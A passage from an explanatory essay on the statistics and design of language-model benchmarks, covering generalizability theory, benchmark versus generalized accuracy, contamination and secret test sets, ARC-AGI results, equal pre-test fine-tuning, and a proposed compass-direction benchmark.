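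The first precaution for spatial tests is to score answers leniently. Cohn and Blackwell asked for a bare direction but also accepted replies such as "The lake is to the west". The next precaution is to check a few careful rewordings against the original prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) does this for a non-spatial test of which of two subjects a model would help first. The study compared 262 prompts with paraphrases, grouping related prompts when calculating the confidence intervals. It found no reliable change in four models, though other rewordings could still have an effect.

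### Planning a test with generalizability theory

The variance formula for templates is a simple case of generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and others developed for measurements of people, such as exam marks that depend on the examiner and the choice of task. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply it to language models. Researchers first decide what the scores should distinguish, called the object of measurement, which in a benchmark would be the models. They then list the conditions that could reasonably have been different, called facets, such as the prompt families, wordings and repeated runs. They also define which versions of each facet are acceptable, excluding, for example, paraphrases that change what the test measures.

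The work then has two stages. A G-study (G for generalizability) is a pilot in which researchers vary the facets and estimate how much variance each contributes. A D-study (D for decision) uses those estimates to predict the error of other designs before anyone pays for them. For one model that answers N questions in V wordings, with R runs of each, the prediction is:

Variance of the mean score = σ²(question)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(question × wording)/(N × V) + σ²(run)/(N × V × R)

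Here σ² is the variance from each source, and the third term covers questions that are hard only in certain wordings. This formula suits rewordings because researchers can put every question in every wording. Families need the formula with T and m because each question belongs to only one family. For example, nobody can ask the lake question about a road.

The second term doesn't depend on N. A confidence interval that ignores it narrows as questions are added, but it narrows around the score for one wording. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The study replaced the voters with models. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

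Repeating runs is usually the least effective way to make a score more reliable. Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three models, each using four versions of the instructions. Agreement between repeated runs of one model with one version was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single rating was 0.74 when variation across models and instructions counted as error. Five runs of the same setup raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two versions raised it to 0.88.

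Whether to add questions or templates first depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so it was best to add questions until they ran out and only then add wordings. On a benchmark with six templates and hundreds of questions in each, between-template variance dominates, and adding questions would barely help.

A pilot also has to be large enough to estimate the variance reliably. Kishore estimated the variance between four prompts at 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. A spatial pilot with six families would have the same problem. If family scores follow a normal distribution and the pilot gives a standard deviation of 20 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 49. The comparison of seen and unseen families would then need between 25 and 380 families in each group. Kishore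 recommends six to ten checked wordings instead of three or four, and the case for a larger pilot is even stronger with families because they vary more.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

A score's uncertainty also depends on what the score measures. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it.

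GPT-4.5's benchmark accuracy on the cardinal directions is 83.3% with almost no uncertainty, because the researchers asked every question in the benchmark. Only variation between runs could change it. Its generalized accuracy could be very different, and has a standard error of 16.7 points. The usual standard error of 0.5 points is too large for benchmark accuracy and much too small for generalized accuracy.

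Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same average can also come from different kinds of failure. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a test of logical arguments. On the tables, a model tended to get each question consistently right or consistently wrong, whereas on the arguments it was more likely to change its answer when asked again. Repeated runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the arguments than for the tables.

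These results come from a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every language model together. It gives narrower intervals than simple averages, but only if its assumptions hold. For a benchmark made from templates, the model would need a separate effect for each template. Otherwise it would treat 960 road questions as 960 independent pieces of evidence.

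Benchmark accuracy is enough for a product that will only receive the kinds of question in the benchmark. Calling the score a measure of spatial reasoning is a claim about generalized accuracy, and it requires some account of which families count as spatial reasoning. There is no complete list of these families to sample from, so a practical substitute is to list types of inference and settings in advance, have several people write families for them, and choose the test families at random.

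### Choosing on one set and confirming on another

Researchers who test many templates have to decide which score to report. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends the average over many templates for measuring robustness, and each model's score on its best prompt for building a product. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) favors estimating the whole range of scores. The 5th percentile across templates shows what an unskilled user might get, and the 95th shows what an expert might get. The method runs a small share of the questions in each of 100 templates and estimates the remaining results with a statistical model, which takes about as much computation as running two templates in full.

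The highest of several scores is biased upwards, because some of its lead is luck. If ten wordings are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will on average be about 3 points above the true value. Messing estimated that the best of 27 tries on a sample of Chatbot Arena data would gain 56 points on the site's rating scale with one judge and one prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the estimated gain to 32 points.

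The remedy is to choose on one set of templates and measure on another. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues wanted to pick the one-third of their models that gained most from reasoning in writing before answering. They drew 24 templates to pick the models and another 24 to check the choice. Because the draws could repeat a template, they checked the choice only on templates they hadn't used to make it. Their templates varied the instructions and layout but kept the text of the questions, so the check could show whether the choice held for new wordings, but not for new kinds of question.

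For a fair check, each prompt family has to go entirely into either the choosing set or the held-out set. A family also stops being a fair check once researchers act on its results. If Andreakis and colleagues had tested their final model on river banks and then changed the training data because of a poor score, that family would have joined the choosing set, and they would have needed a new family for the next check.

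## How can a test stay informative once developers train for it?

A test can stay informative if it includes prompt families that developers haven't been able to practise, and if its designers keep adding new families. Keeping only the questions secret protects the test much less, because a developer can practise on any number of similar questions. Some researchers instead give every model the same practice before comparing scores.

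### What each defence hides

| Defence | What the developer doesn't know | What the developer can still practise |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | The exact questions and answers | Other questions from the same templates |
| Fresh questions from a public generator | Which questions the generator will produce | As many questions as they like from the same generator |
| Secret templates | The wording | The same inference in other words |
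| Secret rules | Which inference the questions call for | Spatial reasoning in general |

In the lake-and-island experiments by Andreakis and colleagues, a small model's performance depended heavily on how the test questions differed from its training questions. The model handled new questions from familiar templates well, but its results on the unseen road template ranged from poor to perfect, and it failed every island question after training only on lakes.

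Secret rules therefore make the hardest test, but they also need the most care, because the designer has to be able to argue that the new rule is part of the skill the test is meant to measure.

### Fresh questions from the same generator

Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* is a generated test that describes, entirely in words, a square board with particles on it, followed by 10 to 200 actions. In a short published example, particle P1 faces south and moves back one step, and then the whole board turns 180 degrees. The question is which way P1 faces at the end, and the answer is north because the particles turn with the board.

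Memorising old answers is no help with new problems of this kind. With only two particles, there are 27 possible actions at each point (three objects, each with four moves and five rotations), so even ten actions can form about 200 trillion sequences:

27^10 = 2 × 10^14

But anyone who has such a generator, or writes a similar one, can also produce millions of practice problems with correct answers with little effort. A model trained on them will learn the answer format and conventions such as counterclockwise turns. It may also become much better at tracking moves, which is a real improvement in the skill, at least on boards like these.

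GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, scored 99% on the 330 problems. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning came next with 84.85%, and the older GPT-5 scored 73.94%. If the five problem lengths are equally common, a problem has 76 actions on average, so a score of 99% allows only about one damaging slip in 7,600 actions:

0.01 / 76 = 0.00013

A model couldn't get a score like that just by knowing which answers are common. The score is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can track long series of moves under stated rules, whether or not OpenAI trained it on similar problems. It doesn't show how well the model would do on other prompt families.

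The low scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 14.85%, while its predecessor o3-mini scored 37.88%. Snorkel AI counts an answer as wrong if the model fails to produce valid output in ten tries, so trouble with the format may have contributed to o4-mini's low score.

Snorkel AI has since archived the test, and its leaderboard includes no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4. A newer model could beat the top score by at most one point. Problems with 1,000 actions might separate the newest models again, but those problems would still come from the same families.

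### Do private benchmarks last longer?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score about the same and it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. They took the five highest scores on each and compared the gap between first and fifth place with its standard error:

R = (highest score − fifth-highest score) / standard error of the difference

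Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and approaches 0 when the gap between them is much larger than chance would produce. It was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

A study of 60 benchmarks found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 56 public ones and the four private ones, which were of similar age, and it advises designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If private benchmarks became saturated 25% of the time and public ones 50%, there would still be a 26% chance that two or more of the four private ones would be saturated, making the two groups look alike. The comparison of 14 templated benchmarks with the 46 others was also inconclusive (p = 0.10).

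Saturation is also the wrong way to judge whether secrecy works. Secret questions are meant to prevent inflated scores, and models that master a skill will all score near the top of a secret test too. Akhtar and colleagues themselves say that saturation is welcome when it reflects mastery. A better check would compare each model's scores on public and secret questions of the same kind.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but partly because of how the index is calculated. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. To limit this effect, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Even with this adjustment, if the top score is 90% and the fifth is 86%, the index is 0.86 for a test of 400 questions and 0.47 for one of 10,000.

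The index also depends on which models are on the leaderboard. SnorkelSpatial's top five scores range from 99% to 52.73%, which gives an index below 0.000001. By this measure the test isn't saturated at all, although the best model has almost no room to improve.

### Secret puzzles and secret games in ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the computer scientist François Chollet started in 2019, rely heavily on secret tests. They aren't purely spatial, but their puzzles use coloured grids and basic geometry. In the first two versions, the model sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so keeping a puzzle secret hides more than keeping a StepGame question secret would.

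ARC-AGI-2 has a public set for training, a private set for an annual contest, and a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles for testing commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the semi-private puzzles could leak because they have passed through the systems of the companies whose models were tested.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues that developers have weakened the benchmark's first two versions, perhaps unintentionally, and that no leak of the secret puzzles was needed. The public puzzles resembled the secret ones, so a developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles would cover most of what the secret set could contain.

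The foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model matched the numbers in a grid to ARC-AGI's colours (3 is green and 6 is magenta), although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or its colours. This shows that the model had learned the format, but it could have done so from the public puzzles, which have been on the web for years. The match is therefore weak evidence of training on lookalike puzzles, and it doesn't show how much any such training raised the score.

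ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones, and the designers made the private games to be unlike the public ones. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with a person. If a person needs 10 actions for a level and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%.

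At first the newest models scored almost nothing. The table follows successive OpenAI models.

| Model | Setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | At launch, March 2026 | 0.20% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the two Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September. Scores on the test rose from near zero to near the maximum in six months.

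Some of the change comes from the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the official harness confused the company's model by discarding its private reasoning after every action. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The fairer comparison uses the standard harness for both, and the increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

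Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The semi-private games could have leaked, because earlier OpenAI models had played them through the company's own systems. The contest on the fully private games is a useful check because its entries run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 72.56%, which a leak of the semi-private games would not easily explain.

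But contest teams design their systems for this kind of game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions and keeps files of the confirmed and rejected guesses. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. The team was able to prepare a good general strategy even though the games were kept secret.

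How well preparation carries over can vary greatly from game to game. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% either way.

The older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also nearly solved. The winning contest score on the private set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, according to Faisal. By then GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. A new version of either test would need games or puzzles that differ from both the public and the secret ones.

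### Giving every model the same practice

Designers can also equalise practice rather than try to prevent it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, compares the problem to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a better one hasn't. The remedy is to give both the same preparation.

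In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They scored each one on the test questions of the same benchmark, then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Leaving ties aside, tau converts into the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order:

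(1 + 0.52) / 2 = 76%

(1 + 0.76) / 2 = 88%

Equal practice therefore halved the disagreement, from 24% of pairs to 12%.

Another experiment shows more directly that the method removes an unfair advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of a group of older models on the test task. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on general knowledge and 22.3 points higher on school mathematics. After the researchers gave both groups the same further training, the copies' lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

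Giving all models equal practice shows which is likely to be best after fine-tuning, which helps someone choosing a model to adapt. It doesn't show how well a model works as sold, since a customer who asks for directions won't fine-tune it first. Nor does it show whether the skill extends beyond the prompt families they practised on. On the lake-and-island benchmark, four small models all reached 100% after suitable training, so the test could no longer rank them. Letting all models practise on some families and testing them on others would avoid this problem.

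The method also has practical limits. Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, many benchmarks come without training data, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. The choice of practice data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection its 1,000 fine-tuning examples came from.

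One proposed method needs only one solved example. The model first practises on that example by reinforcement learning. It then practises on the test questions without their answers and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this practice, models specially trained for mathematics scored an average of 27 points higher than the model they were built from. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead. On a test built from templates, however, this reward could teach a model that usually misreads the road question to misread it every time.

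If everyone accepted equal practice, developers would have less reason to train for the benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* models the contest between developers as a game. With ordinary testing, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers do, at least one of them could do better by spending a little more or less on the benchmark while the others keep their plans. With equal practice before the test, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. This is a mathematical result about idealised developers, and it requires a designer who can fine-tune every model.

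### A design for one text benchmark

A designer can combine these ideas even without access to the models' training. The following plan is for a test about compass directions.

1. State the skill. Given a short English text that settles the answer, the model has to name the direction of one thing from another. The designer lists eight kinds of inference that count, such as reversing a relation, chaining two relations, telling the inside of a boundary from the outside, and following a route.
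2. Collect templates from several people. Twelve writers who don't see each other's work each write one family for each kind of inference, which makes 96 families. With three wordings per family, there are 288 templates. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 have a useful test for families that are too alike, which is whether one program can solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. The lake and the park would fail this test because the same program solves both.
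3. Verify the answers. The writers also state each relation as a step on a grid, and a program works out the answer. Two people then check every template against its formal version, because the program can't notice a sentence with the wrong meaning. At StepGame's error rate of 6.5%, about 19 of the 288 templates would be faulty.
4. Balance the answers. Each family has 24 questions, so that each of the eight directions is correct once in each wording.
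5. Audit the questions for shortcuts, and rewrite any family that a simple program can answer well without the sentences that state the relations.
6. Split by family. The designer sorts the families into 48 pairs that call for the same kind of inference and are about equally hard for people and for open models running offline. Sixteen pairs go into an unreleased reserve. For each of the other 32, a coin toss decides which family to publish, along with its generator, and which to keep secret.
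7. Split by combination. The public generator never produces certain pairs of relations, which appear only in the secret test.
8. Report the scores on public and secret families separately, with the gap between them.
9. Replace used families. Each year, the eight pairs that have been in use longest leave the test, and the designer publishes them in full. Eight pairs from the reserve take their place.

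For the split by combination, each question defines a step north-east as one block north and one block east, so that distances are clear. The table lists four pairs of steps to withhold, each with a public pair that gives the same answer.

| Withheld pair | Matching public pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| North, south-east | South, north-east | East |
| South, north-west | North, south-west | West |
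| East, south-west | West, south-east | South |
| West, north-east | East, north-west | North |

Each column of pairs uses all eight directions exactly once, and the two columns have the same answers and problems of the same length. If a model does worse on the withheld pairs, unfamiliar words and longer problems can't be the reason. Swapping the two steps or asking the question from the other end never turns a withheld pair into a public one. The comparison takes 96 questions if it uses the four public families about chaining. The secret families should use only public pairs, so that the effects of new pairs and new families stay separate.

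The designer should run existing models on both halves before publishing anything. Because a coin toss made the split, their average gap should be close to zero. Suppose that a model released a year later scores 90% on the public families and 74% on the secret ones. If family scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, the standard error of the gap is:

√(2 × 20² × (1 − 0.5)) / √32 = 3.5 points

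The 16-point gap then has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 23 points, so the public score clearly overstates how well the model handles new families. If the model instead scored 90% on both halves, the skill would seem to extend to new families of these eight kinds, even if the developer had trained heavily on the public ones.

The main expense is people's time. If a family takes two hours to write, and each of two readers spends five minutes on each template, the whole set takes 240 hours. The reserve lasts only two years, so the writers would have to add 16 families a year, which takes another 40 hours annually. Testing a model costs much less. The 1,632 questions would cost about $130 at the rate Cohn and Blackwell paid for o1, whereas ARC Prize's two Astra runs cost about $19,000 and $26,000.

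The design also depends on trust. Each writer knows eight of the 96 families and must not pass them on, and the organisation that runs the test knows them all. The organisation can run open-weight models on its own computers, but a company that runs a closed model receives every secret question during the first test. The company could use them to train its next model, even if it has promised not to. Comparing scores on the eight newest secret families with scores on the 24 older ones would help reveal this, but with so few families the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 points.

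Outsiders also have to trust the organisation to report scores correctly and not swap questions to favour a model. The organisation can make swapped questions detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of each secret family at the start. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the file's contents but changes if anyone alters them. When the family becomes public, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.
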